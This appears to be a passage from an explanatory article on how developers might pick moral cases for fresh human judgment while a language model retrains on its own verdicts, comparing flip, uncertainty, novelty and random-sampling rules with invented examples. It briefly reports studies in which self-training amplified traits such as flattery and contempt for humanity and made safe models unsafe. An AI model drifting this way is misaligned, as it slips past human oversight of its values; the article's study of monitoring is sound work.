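# Choosing Which Moral Cases Need Fresh Human Judgment as an AI Model Revises Itself

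## A model that revises its own moral verdicts, and a limited supply of human ones

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can write fluently. People now ask these models about promises, family quarrels and conduct at work, and organisations use them to screen job applicants and moderate online posts, so what a model treats as right or wrong has practical effects. Developers usually shape this by paying people to write good answers or pick the better of two, then adjusting the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) until its answers resemble what those people wanted.

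Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and people often disagree on moral questions. Partly for that reason, developers increasingly train models on text the models themselves produced. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) lists this practice, along with silent updates by providers and retraining by businesses, among the ordinary events that can shift a model's behaviour without anyone noticing. A model that trains on its own moral answers may answer differently afterwards. It may also handle millions of cases, while its developer can afford human judgments on a few thousand at most, so someone has to choose which cases people will judge.

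### How the loop works

The process has four steps:

1. The model judges a batch of moral cases.
2. It scores or criticises its own answers, for instance by checking them against each other or against a written principle.
3. The developer trains the model on the answers that came out best.
4. The resulting model receives a new batch, and the process starts again.

Each round produces a new *version* of the model. Version 4 has learned from version 3's answers, which reflect what version 3 learned from version 2. None of the four steps requires a person.

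Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, carried out one turn of this loop on moral questions. They started from the base versions of four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as assistants. They sampled 2,024 cases from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday conduct, and 4,096 from ETHICS, a benchmark that sorts its scenarios by moral theory. A typical item gives a statement ("I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat") and a claim about it (that this was clearly wrong), and the model labels the claim true or false.

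The labels came from an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had introduced for other tasks. ICM looks for the set of labels that hangs together best by the model's own lights. It gives every candidate set *D* a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. The algorithm hides each label in turn, computes the probability the model assigns to that label given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as a pair of labels that makes A better than B and also B better than A, and α sets the weight of P(D) relative to I(D). Without I(D), the search can end in a useless solution, such as giving every case the same label.

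Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with a handful of cases labelled at random (eight worked well), picks another case, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the labels already there. Then it repairs any contradictions and recomputes the score. It keeps the new label if the score has risen, and may keep it even if the score has fallen, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. It can also revisit earlier cases, so bad starting labels tend to get corrected. The developer then fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further, on the finished set.

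On the Norm Bank sample, Alizadeh and colleagues found that ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models, more often than the same models' chat versions did. Fine-tuning on these labels raised agreement slightly further, and for three of the four models doing so slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels. Results on ETHICS were more uneven. On commonsense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smallest Llama model and from 67% to 96% for a Mistral model of similar size. On utilitarian comparisons, where the model must say which of two situations is more pleasant, the same two models started near chance and reached only 60%. In a separate test that paired statements of human rights with 213 social groups, the base models failed to affirm the right in 11.97% of cases, the chat versions in 9.85% and ICM in 4.1%.

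These are strong results for a method that uses no human labels in training. But going by the paper's description of its baselines, the human-label arm fine-tunes chat models, whereas the self-label arm starts from base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. ETHICS also leaves out items on which its raters disagreed, so a score on it measures how well self-labelling recovers judgments that most raters shared, and is little evidence about contested cases.

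The experiment also stops after one pass, with the partial exception of a reward model (a second model that grades answers during training) that was trained on an earlier model's verdicts. The researchers labelled 4,000 cases with ICM, trained a first reward model on them, used it to label the rest of about 199,000 cases, and trained a final reward model on all of them. The final model agreed with human labels 71.3–75.4% of the time, close to the rate for a counterpart trained on human labels. That is lower than ICM's own score on the Norm Bank sample, but the set-ups differ too much to attribute the gap to drift.

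Coherent labels can still be wrong, because answers can fit one another and reflect the wrong idea. Wen and colleagues, for example, tested ICM on a deliberately odd preference, for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying failure. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all the label-free methods tested tracked the statements' political leaning instead. On a mixture of maths solutions and normative political claims, the methods were about as confident on the politics as on the maths. The tests covered prompting methods and probes of the model's internal activity but not fine-tuning, so the finding bears on ICM only by analogy. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026)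 gives a theoretical account in which methods of this family succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the truth about the task. If a base model's moral sense is lopsided, training on its most coherent labels will presumably make it more consistently lopsided.

### What happens over many rounds

Evidence on longer loops comes mostly from outside ethics. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, and then trained each new model on text from the one before. Most of their experiments reset the weights to the original model at every cycle, so that only the text carried over from one cycle to the next. In these experiments, the trait usually held steady or faded. It grew in 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents as training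 text.

When they instead kept the weights from cycle to cycle and trained the model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's, the trait often increased, in some runs nearly to its maximum. An AI judge scored the traits, and none of them is a moral verdict. Still, the contrast suggests that a loop carrying its weights forward deserves closer monitoring than one that starts afresh each time.

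Two other studies are less closely related. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six commercial models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring in the text, even in a run of 101 revisions. But the weights never changed, and Stroganov notes that he measured the wording of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tracked a drift index over as many as 20 improvement cycles on coding, maths and truthfulness. The index rose early and levelled off, but the paper reports the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and about 91%, so it is hard to rely on.

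*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models from every major provider departed further from a human baseline. The sample was small, and commercial releases differ in many ways besides any training on their own outputs. None of this directly tests what happens when a model revises its moral verdicts for many rounds while people check each version. The closest warning comes from safety tests, where repeated self-distillation (training a model on its own answers) has made safe models unsafe.

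### Verdicts, flips and drift

To compare versions of a model, one must reduce its answer to each moral case to a simple choice, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable", called a *verdict*. This loses information, because the model's reasons can change while its verdict stays the same. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), switching on step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-5.5's verdict in 6% of scenarios but changed the ethical framework it cited in 11%. However, people can classify answers more reliably when there are fewer categories. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people sorted models' free-form advice on personal conflicts into categories. They agreed on 66.1% of answers with five categories and 88.7% with two (narrator to blame or not).

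A *flip* is a case on which two versions of the model give different verdicts. *Agreed cases* are those on which both versions give the same verdict, right or wrong. *Moral drift* is a rise, over successive versions, in the share of cases where the model's verdict differs from human judgment.

An invented example shows why flips must be distinguished from drift. A woman with a serious diagnosis asks her son not to tell his sister until after the sister's wedding, three weeks away, and he keeps quiet. Version 3 labels his silence acceptable and version 4 labels it unacceptable. If most people think the news was the mother's to give, the flip is an error, perhaps because version 4 learned a crude rule from its own labels, that keeping things from relatives is dishonest. If most people think the sister had a right to know, version 3 was wrong and the flip is an improvement. The flip may also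 be noise, since each version might answer "not acceptable" six times out of ten and "acceptable" the other four.

Noise of this kind is common. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, three times each with identical wording, and the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of them. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which a single version contradicted itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. He recommends first running a null test, which involves drawing two samples of answers from the same model and checking that the measured difference is zero. If a developer skips this test and finds that 5% of verdicts flipped between versions, the flips may all be noise.

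Suppose that noise is under control and that the set of cases and people's judgments of them are fixed. Among N cases, let A be the number of verdicts that flip away from human judgment and T the number that flip towards it. The share of verdicts that depart from human judgment then changes by (A − T)/N. With 10,000 cases and 300 flips, 180 away and 120 towards, the share rises by 0.6 percentage points, although 3% of verdicts changed. Cases where the verdict stays the same add nothing to this change, even if they include most of the model's errors.

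Outside those assumptions, drift can happen without any flip between neighbouring versions. Suppose people do side with the son, and version 4's crude rule survives into versions 5 and 6. The verdict flipped between versions 3 and 4, but versions 5 and 6 agree on the case, so a check that compares only neighbouring versions will not flag it again while the rule survives. If new cases then arrive, about a colleague's unannounced pregnancy or a friend's planned resignation, versions 5 and 6 both apply the rule and get them wrong. The share of departures from human judgment rises even though the two versions never disagree. The same would happen if the model's verdicts stayed the same while people changed their minds.

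### Two uses for a human judgment

A *fresh label* is a new human judgment of a case, made without seeing the model's verdict, which might sway the judge. The labels in the Norm Bank and ETHICS are not fresh, because other researchers collected them years earlier for other purposes. The *pool* is the set of unlabelled cases that the developer can send to people, and the *selection rule* is the procedure for choosing among them.

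Developers may want fresh labels to measure drift, by estimating how often the current version departs from human judgment across the whole pool, or to correct the model, by adding the labels to its training data. Wen and colleagues designed their method to avoid human labels in training, but they still want people to check whether a model interprets its written principles as intended, which is a form of measurement.

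A selection rule that is good for correcting the model can be poor for measuring its errors, and vice versa. In the same invented pool of 10,000 cases and 300 flips, suppose that the new version departs from human judgment in 10% of all cases and that the developer can pay for 200 labels. If the developer uses them all on flips, about 120 will reveal an error that training can then work on, but they will give no information about the 9,700 agreed cases, which contain 820 of the 1,000 errors in this example. If the developer uses them on a random draw instead, they will give a fair estimate of the 10% but only about 20 errors to learn from. A label used for correction also becomes mostly useless for measurement, because once the model has trained on a case, its verdict there is no longer a fair sign of how it handles cases it has not trained on.

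One way to choose cases for people to judge is to pick those where the model has changed its verdict, is unsure, or has met something unlike its earlier cases. Another is to draw cases at random. A third is to test every version of the model on the same list of settled questions, on which nearly everyone agrees. Advocates of these designs disagree about whether drift shows up as disagreement or doubt, or whether a model can be consistently and confidently wrong. They also disagree about how many labels each design needs and how reliable human answers to hard cases are, including whether a changed verdict that people reject might be moral progress. Each design leaves different parts of ethics without any human check.

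## The case for asking humans about changed, uncertain and novel cases

People who favour sending changed, uncertain and novel cases to human judges argue that a label on a case the model already handles well teaches it very little. They conclude that a developer with few labels should use them where the answer is in doubt.

Information theory puts a number on "very little". Suppose the model gives one of its two possible answers a probability of p, and that it turns out to be right that often. The expected information in a person's answer, measured in bits, is then the *entropy*:

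H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The expected information from a person's answer is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.14 bits when p is 0.98. Confirming that it is wrong to blame a colleague for one's own mistake takes a person about as long as judging a real dilemma, but supplies about a seventh of the information. The calculation holds only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and critics doubt that they are once a model has drifted.

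Researchers call this approach *active learning*, in which the model's current state determines which examples people label. They have long used it for tasks such as tagging parts of speech, and more recently for preference learning, where people compare two answers to the same prompt and a model learns to predict their choices. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, argue that a model's uncertainty varies sharply from prompt to prompt, so labelling all prompts alike wastes money on those where the answer is already clear. They cite a theoretical result by Das and colleagues (2025) that spending a realistic budget on randomly chosen prompts leaves the trained model worse than the best available one by a fixed amount.

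The argument is stronger for a model that revises itself. When two versions give opposite verdicts on a case, only one can match the human verdict, so every human label on such a case shows which version did better there. On a fixed set of cases, these cases also account for the whole change in the error rate.

Uncertain cases matter because Internal Coherence Maximization labels even the closest calls. If the model leans 52 to 48, the label is close to a guess, yet the next version trains on it as if the model had been sure. A human answer can replace the guess before it becomes training data. Novel cases matter because self-labelling is theorized to work when the pretrained model is already roughly right, which gives little reason to trust it in situations that hardly appear in the model's training text.

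### Five ways to score a case

Advocates of this view agree on the premise but disagree on how to measure doubt. Each rule below gives every case in the pool a score, and the developer asks people to judge the top-scoring cases. In these rules, p₃(x) and p₄(x) are the probabilities that versions 3 and 4 of a model give to the answer "acceptable" on case x, and v₃(x) and v₄(x) are the two versions' verdicts.

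**Disagreement between versions.** The score records whether the case is a flip:

F(x) = 1 if v₄(x) ≠ v₃(x), and 0 otherwise

The developer needs to sample both versions' verdicts several times on the same pool of cases to separate real flips from noise. Measuring the size of the change, |p₄(x) − p₃(x)|, also catches a verdict that has dropped from 95% to 55% without flipping. Comparing version 4 with version 1 as well would catch verdicts that changed several rounds ago.

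**Disagreement in a committee.** Singhal and colleagues trace this rule, *query by committee*, to Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992). The developer trains K models that differ in their starting weights or in the sample of data they saw, and lets them vote. If Vⱼ members vote for answer j, the *vote entropy* is

VE(x) = −Σⱼ (Vⱼ/K) · log₂(Vⱼ/K)

With two possible answers, this measure is 0 when the committee is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses a simpler measure, the variance q(1 − q), where q is the share of members on one side. It ranks cases in the same order when there are two answers. The rule requires several models that can differ, so Singhal and colleagues tie each member to its own random starting weights.

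**Small margin or high entropy.** The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers:

M(x) = |2p₄(x) − 1|

The developer picks the cases with the smallest margin. With two answers, these are also the cases with the highest entropy. This rule needs the least computation because it uses one probability from one model. But a probability near 0.5 may mean either that the model has too little information about the case or that people really do disagree about it, and the margin is the same for both.

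**Mutual information.** This rule, often called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), tries to separate those two kinds of doubt. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a form of it to choose comparisons for robot-control tasks. If pₖ(x) is the probability from committee member k and p̄(x) is the average, the score is

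I(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/K) · Σₖ H(pₖ(x))

The first term is the total uncertainty in the committee's averaged answer. The second is the average uncertainty in the members' individual answers. If every member puts the case at 50–50, the terms cancel and the score is zero, because a label would give no reason to favor one member over another. The score is high when members give confident but conflicting answers.

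To use the rule properly, the developer needs a sample of all the models that are plausible given the existing labels, and sampling large neural networks takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik reduce the computation by varying the network's parameters only within a small subspace, from which they can draw as many models as they like.

**Novelty.** The last score ignores the model's verdict and measures how far a case lies from anything that people have already labelled:

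N(x) = minᵢ [1 − cos(e(x), e(xᵢ))]

Here e(x) is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text, and the xᵢ are the labelled cases. The developer needs an embedding model and a record of past labels. The distance between two texts is only a rough measure of how much they differ morally. Two stories set at weddings may have similar embeddings even if one is about a secret and the other about a debt.

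### Five cases, five different choices

The following cases and numbers are invented. Version 4 has four copies, each trained on a different random part of the same self-labelled data. Its verdict comes from their average. The figures are probabilities of "acceptable".

| Case | Version 3 | Four copies of version 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: a son keeps his mother's illness from his sister until after her wedding | 0.70 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.30 |
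| Tenant: a departing tenant doesn't warn the next one about a noisy neighbour | 0.40 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Messages: a father reads his fifteen-year-old's messages because she has become withdrawn | 0.55 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Medicine: a nurse takes sealed medicine that her hospital is about to destroy and gives it to an uninsured neighbour | 0.80 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.725 |
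| Voice: a man uses a copy of his dead father's voice to phone his grandmother, who has dementia and asks for her son every day | 0.10 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05 |

The next table gives the scores, with each rule's choice in bold. The distances are assumed; everything else follows from the formulas.

| Case | Flip | Vote entropy | Margin | Mutual information | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
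| Diagnosis | **yes** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Tenant | no | **1.00** | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Messages | no | 0 | **0.04** | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Medicine | no | 0.81 | 0.45 | **0.47** | 0.25 |
| Voice | no | 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | **0.70** |

A developer who can get only one label would send a different case to a person under each rule. The diagnosis case is the only one where the model's answer flipped, but all four copies of version 4 now agree on it, so a committee drawn only from version 4 would not detect the change. The tenant case splits the votes two against two, though none of the copies is confident. On the medicine case, the averaged answer has an entropy of 0.85 bits and the copies' own entropies average 0.38, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty that a label could help resolve. Perhaps one copy has learned that taking hospital property is theft regardless of what happens to it next.

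The messages case shows why the choice between margin and mutual information matters in ethics. All four copies put it almost exactly at 50–50. If people are also evenly divided, the label depends on who happens to be asked, and training on one person's answer would teach the model more certainty than people have as a group. If most people side with the father, or most side against him, all four copies are missing something that a few labels would reveal. Mutual information is near zero either way, so a developer who relied on it alone would not ask for those labels and would not learn which is true.

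Singhal and colleagues go further and drop any comparison on which the members' own entropies average more than 0.6, out of a maximum of about 0.69, because they consider it inherently ambiguous. The filter brought a small, steady gain in their experiments. In the invented pool, it would remove the diagnosis, tenant and messages cases, which include the only flip. That loss may not matter much when training a generally helpful assistant, but a developer watching for moral drift would discard the dilemmas on which people's views are hardest to guess.

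### The record in preference learning

The closest experiments on these rules come from preference learning. None concerns moral drift, and they differ in who or what supplied the labels. Most use a model in which each answer a has a hidden quality score r(a), and a person prefers a to b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). A *near-tie* is a pair of answers with almost equal scores, so people's choices between them are close to random.

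Committee disagreement became prominent in this field through Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained software agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without access to the score. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, a reward model learned to predict those choices, and the agent learned to get high rewards from that model. To choose which pairs to show, the researchers drew ten times as many as they needed, had three reward models predict the winner of each, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

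With 700 human labels per robotics task, the method produced agents that nearly matched others trained on the true score. But when Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs, they found that choosing pairs by disagreement had made performance worse on some tasks. They called the selection rule a crude approximation, and thought that ideally one would choose queries by the expected value of the information they bring. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation that investigated these mixed results, concluded that whether active selection beats random selection depends on two properties that vary strongly with the task.

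That comparison of rules used synthetic labels computed from the true score. In the Atari games, training with human labels often worked only about as well as training with 40% fewer synthetic labels. The gap may come from human error, inconsistency between labellers, or an uneven rate of labelling. This suggests that savings measured with a simulated judge will shrink when real people answer.

Another of their comparisons gives some support for asking humans about novel cases. When the reward model learned only from labels gathered at the start of training, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. The agent had moved into situations that the early labels didn't cover, and the researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue as the agent changes. A self-revising model can also move beyond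 its early labels. But the researchers kept collecting labels throughout training without favouring unfamiliar clips, so the result supports fresh labels in general more than it supports the distance score.

The most direct evidence for having a trusted judge label the prompts where models disagree comes from Singhal and colleagues. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote 20 candidate answers and every committee member voted for the best one. The judge labelled prompts whose vote entropy was above a threshold, which was recalculated for each batch. The committee's averaged opinion supplied the labels for the rest.

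The researchers compared their method with a standard one that sends every prompt to the judge. The benchmark measures win rate, which is how often a separate language model judges a system's answers to be better than a reference model's. With the new method, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a win rate of 15.3% after 31,500 queries to the judge, compared with 12.9% after 64,000 for the standard method and 14.2% after 45,300 for the strongest rival. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tested in a single run, the new method reached 44.4% after 18,300 queries and the standard method 40.5% after 38,400. On a smaller Llama model, the new method's scores were too close to those of two rival methods for the researchers to claim a clear win.

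Using fewer queries can itself improve results, so the researchers also ran a control that sent the same share of prompts to the judge but chose them at random. Choosing by disagreement did better at every query budget, averaged over three runs on the smaller Llama model. They then tried also sending the judge prompts on which the committee agreed but had little confidence. This raised the number of queries to about 38,000 and made the results slightly worse, which suggests that low confidence adds little when prompts are already chosen by disagreement.

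Singhal and colleagues trained the committee only on the judge's labels, because training it on its own labels would gradually corrupt its estimates. A self-revising model would lack this safeguard if it also chose its own cases for review using a committee trained on its own verdicts. However, the judge was a reward model with perfectly consistent answers, and they say noisy human feedback should be tested next.

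### Near-ties or clear contrasts

Much of this work assumes that near-ties are the most useful comparisons. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, defend a careful version of the claim. They estimate the score difference s(x) between two answers, along with a margin of error D(x), and ask people about the pair with the greatest *remaining uncertainty*:

R(x) = D(x) − |s(x)|

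The aim is to establish which answer is better, and the formula measures how much the margin of error must shrink before that is clear. Whether the margin of error is large or small, a pair needs a label only if its range of plausible values includes zero. Rules based only on the size of the error don't account for this. In a simple theoretical example with d unrelated comparisons, one of them a near-tie of size ε, such a rule needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while a rule based on the formula needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 100 and ε is 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200.

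Zhao and Jun tested the rule on real human labels, so their study is closer to moral judgment than most of the others. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records people's choices between pairs of assistant replies, judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Starting with no labels, they used each rule to reveal 50 recorded choices at a time and trained a simple scoring function on them. Over 50 runs, scorers trained with the new rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained with random selection or four other active rules. Choosing the smallest margin did poorly at first but caught up later. The new rule also did better when two automated reward models graded the reply that each trained scorer picked out of eight, though some differences were within the margin of error.

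The dataset holds one fixed choice for each pair, so the experiment can't show whether a second person would have agreed. This makes the dataset less useful for studying contested questions.

The smallest-margin rule can fail when many near-ties depend on the same factor. In another test, Zhao and Jun built 100 artificial comparisons, 40 of which were near-ties of this kind. The rule selected those 40 for labeling, which provided little information about the others, and it did far worse than every other method, including random selection. A pool of moral cases could easily have this structure. If most of the model's near-ties involved keeping secrets, the rule would request hundreds of judgments about secrecy and very few about anything else.

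*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports that focusing on near-ties greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it tested this only in simulation. The study gave 100 items hidden quality scores and used a formula to generate the judges' answers, including ties. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds, like a chess tournament. After each round, it pairs the items whose next result is most uncertain, as measured by p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. In one experiment with about 550 comparisons, its estimates tracked the hidden scores better than estimates from randomly chosen pairs. They also tracked the scores better than estimates from methods that compared every item with every other, which takes 4,950 comparisons.

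In a second experiment, random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain. The reported saving of about 86% assumes that Swiss InfoGain used about 2,500 comparisons, well above the 550 in the first experiment, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The simulated judges also shared a single underlying ranking, which is a poor assumption for moral questions.

Some evidence weighs against asking only about the most uncertain comparisons. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, mixed two ways of choosing a rival to the current best option. One picked the rival whose chance of winning was most uncertain, and the other drew a rival from the strongest contenders. In 38 runs on a standard mathematical test problem, an equal mix needed the fewest queries.

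A more serious challenge comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which found that pairs with a large predicted gap in quality can be more useful than near-ties. For each prompt, the researchers collected answers from 30 openly available language models, and a small committee estimated each answer's quality and its uncertainty about that estimate. A selection rule chose two answers, and another language model, standing in for human judges, scored them for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers used the chosen pairs to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters and, separately, to train a reward model.

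The table gives the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks after fine-tuning, and the gain on a reward-model benchmark.

| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest joint uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large gap, from random draws of plausible scores | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large gap, from optimistic estimates | +0.120 | +0.339 |
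| Large model against small one, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, choosing uncertain pairs did worse than choosing at random, and its advantage for the reward model was slightly below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. The rules that chose pairs with large gaps did well on both measures. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs did, hence the paper's claim that one-sixth of the data can be enough. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a strong answer beside a weak one gives a clearer signal than two good answers of similar quality. Random selection also did fairly well for reward models. They take this as a sign that variety matters there, which favours looking for unfamiliar cases.

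The last row of the table shows that the finding weakens the active-learning argument less than it may seem. The method in that row, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, pairs an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model of the same family and assumes that the large model's is better. Nobody judges either answer, yet these pairs gave the largest fine-tuning gain. A pair can therefore be a good training example even when its label is predictable. The active-learning argument is about how much a person's answer adds to what the developer already knows, and a person's answer adds very little on such pairs. The same method did much worse than random selection for reward models, which are trained to predict people's choices, and measuring moral drift is closer to that task.

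Flips may offer some of both benefits. Suppose versions 3 and 4 advise the son with the secret, one telling him to wait until after the wedding and the other to phone his sister tonight. The answers differ in substance, and the developer doesn't know in advance which one people will prefer. But opposite advice doesn't guarantee a large gap in quality. If people are split on what the son should do, the pair is a near-tie.

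## The case for asking humans about random cases

Rules that look for changed or uncertain cases depend on the model's own verdicts and probabilities. If an error leaves both looking normal, these rules won't send the case to a person. Supporters of random selection object that the model's outputs in effect determine which of its judgments people check. They prefer to draw cases by chance from the whole set, as opinion pollsters draw names from a population, because no one knows beforehand which ones will be surprising.

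For a moral model, the developer lists the pool and uses a random number generator to pick n cases, so that every case is equally likely to be chosen. Humans give these cases fresh labels, and the share that differ from the model's verdicts estimates how often humans would disagree with the model across the whole pool. The margin of error shrinks as n grows. This method doesn't rely on the model's probabilities, so it works even if the model is confidently wrong or two versions make the same mistake.

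Random selection can also turn up errors that nobody suspected. If one kind of mistake affects a share s of the pool, the chance that n random cases include at least one example is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If humans label 200 random cases, the chance that at least one shows a given mistake is almost 100% when the mistake affects 5% of cases and 87% when it affects 1%. The developer doesn't need a theory about what has gone wrong. But a random sample represents only the pool it comes from. If the developer builds the pool from last year's conversations, the sample can't show how the model handles a dilemma that first arose this year.

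### How a whole group of cases can escape notice

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, gave a simple example of how a learner that asks only about doubtful cases can settle on a wrong answer. The cases lie along a line in four groups, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the total. The learner may use only a single cutoff, giving one label to every case above it and the other to every case below.

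A moral version with invented content but the same proportions and error rates might have 10,000 secrets, each scored from 0 to 100 for the harm it does. The learner has to choose the score above which a secret is unacceptable.

| Kind of secret | Harm score | Cases | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents and surprise parties | 0–5 | 4,500 | acceptable |
| Small overpayments that someone pockets | 10–12 | 500 | not acceptable |
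| Bad news that someone delays | 30–70 | 500 | acceptable below 50, not acceptable above |
| Hidden debts and affairs | 95–100 | 4,500 | not acceptable |

The learner starts with labels for ten random cases. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten is a pocketed overpayment. Suppose none is, and that the most harmful secret people accepted scores 3 while the least harmful one they rejected scores 99. The learner sets its cutoff halfway between them, at 51, and requests a label for the unlabelled case closest to the cutoff, where it is least certain. This is a case of delayed news, which people reject, so the cutoff moves to 27, halfway between 3 and 51. The closest case is now the delayed news at 30, which people accept, so the cutoff moves up to about 40. Further labels move it to 46, then 48, and it settles at 50.

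With that cutoff, the learner judges all the delayed news correctly and all 500 pocketed overpayments wrongly, an error rate of 5%. A cutoff of 8 would have got the overpayments right and only 250 pieces of delayed news wrong, an error rate of 2.5%. The learner misses the better cutoff because an overpayment's score of 11 is so far from its current cutoff that the case looks easy. It would ask about an overpayment only after using up all 500 pieces of delayed news. In Dasgupta and Hsu's version the supply of cases never runs out, so the learner never asks about an overpayment, however many labels the developer buys. A random sample of 200 would include about ten overpayments, and the learner would have judged all of them wrongly.

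*Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta, 2011) describes a learner that avoids this problem while still asking only about doubtful cases. The learner keeps every cutoff that fits the labels so far and asks about any case on which those cutoffs disagree. After the first ten labels, every cutoff between 3 and 99 still fits, so this learner will ask about the overpayments. The method is hard to apply to a large language model. In its simplest form, the developer would have to train the model twice for each case, once with each possible answer, to see whether both are compatible with the earlier labels. Using a committee of a few copies takes less computation, but copies that learned from the same self-labelled data could all settle on a cutoff near 50.

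Researchers have seen the same failure when training programs to sort documents. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen warn that active learning can miss entire clusters of relevant documents. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) give evidence that no general and efficient method both reduces the bias and correctly identifies which classes the learner has mastered. They also describe some situations where active learning can still succeed.

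A large language model has an advantage over these learners because it has been trained on text about a vast range of everyday conduct before anyone labels a case. Its training loop can still introduce a crude rule, such as that small harms are always acceptable, and the model will then be just as confident about the overpayments as the learner with a cutoff of 50. Dasgupta and Hsu also expect the problem to be worse when cases differ in many ways, as moral cases do, because there are more places where a neglected group can go unnoticed.

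### Changes where the model has no doubt

In a *data stream*, cases arrive continuously and the correct answers may change over time. Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2014) point out in *Active learning with drifting streaming data* that the most uncertain cases usually lie close to the decision boundary, the line at which a model switches from one answer to the other. If the correct answers change far from that line, a learner that asks only about uncertain cases may miss the change and fail to adapt.

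Suppose a model gives a 97% probability that it is acceptable for parents to post photographs of their young children online, and public opinion then turns against the practice. The model's probability stays at 97%, so a rule that selects uncertain cases still won't select this one. In a self-revising loop, the model's judgments may instead change while people's stay the same. Either way, the model's judgments can differ from people's in cases where the model is confident, so the warning should carry over, although it comes from work on much simpler classifiers.

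Zliobaite and colleagues developed three strategies for such streams. The strategies consider the model's uncertainty, spread labels over time, and include some randomness, so that any kind of case can be selected. The researchers report that the strategies reacted well to unexpected changes wherever these occurred.

A developer could do something similar by reserving part of each version's labels for random cases. If 20 of every 200 labels go to random cases, the chance of drawing at least one pocketed overpayment is 64% for a single version and over 99% across five versions, provided the mistake persists that long. Detection may take several versions, however, and in the meantime each version trains on the mistakes of the one before. Aguiar and Cano propose monitoring the stream for drift and adjusting the labelling budget in response, which could save labels while a model is stable. But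 if the monitor relies on human labels and all of them come from uncertain cases, it will also miss mistakes the model is confident about.

### Labels that outlast the version that chose them

Human labels are expensive, so developers will want to reuse them. They may buy a label because version 4 was uncertain about a case, then use it to train version 9, which is uncertain about different cases. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) studied this problem in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, using small text classifiers that predate today's large language models.

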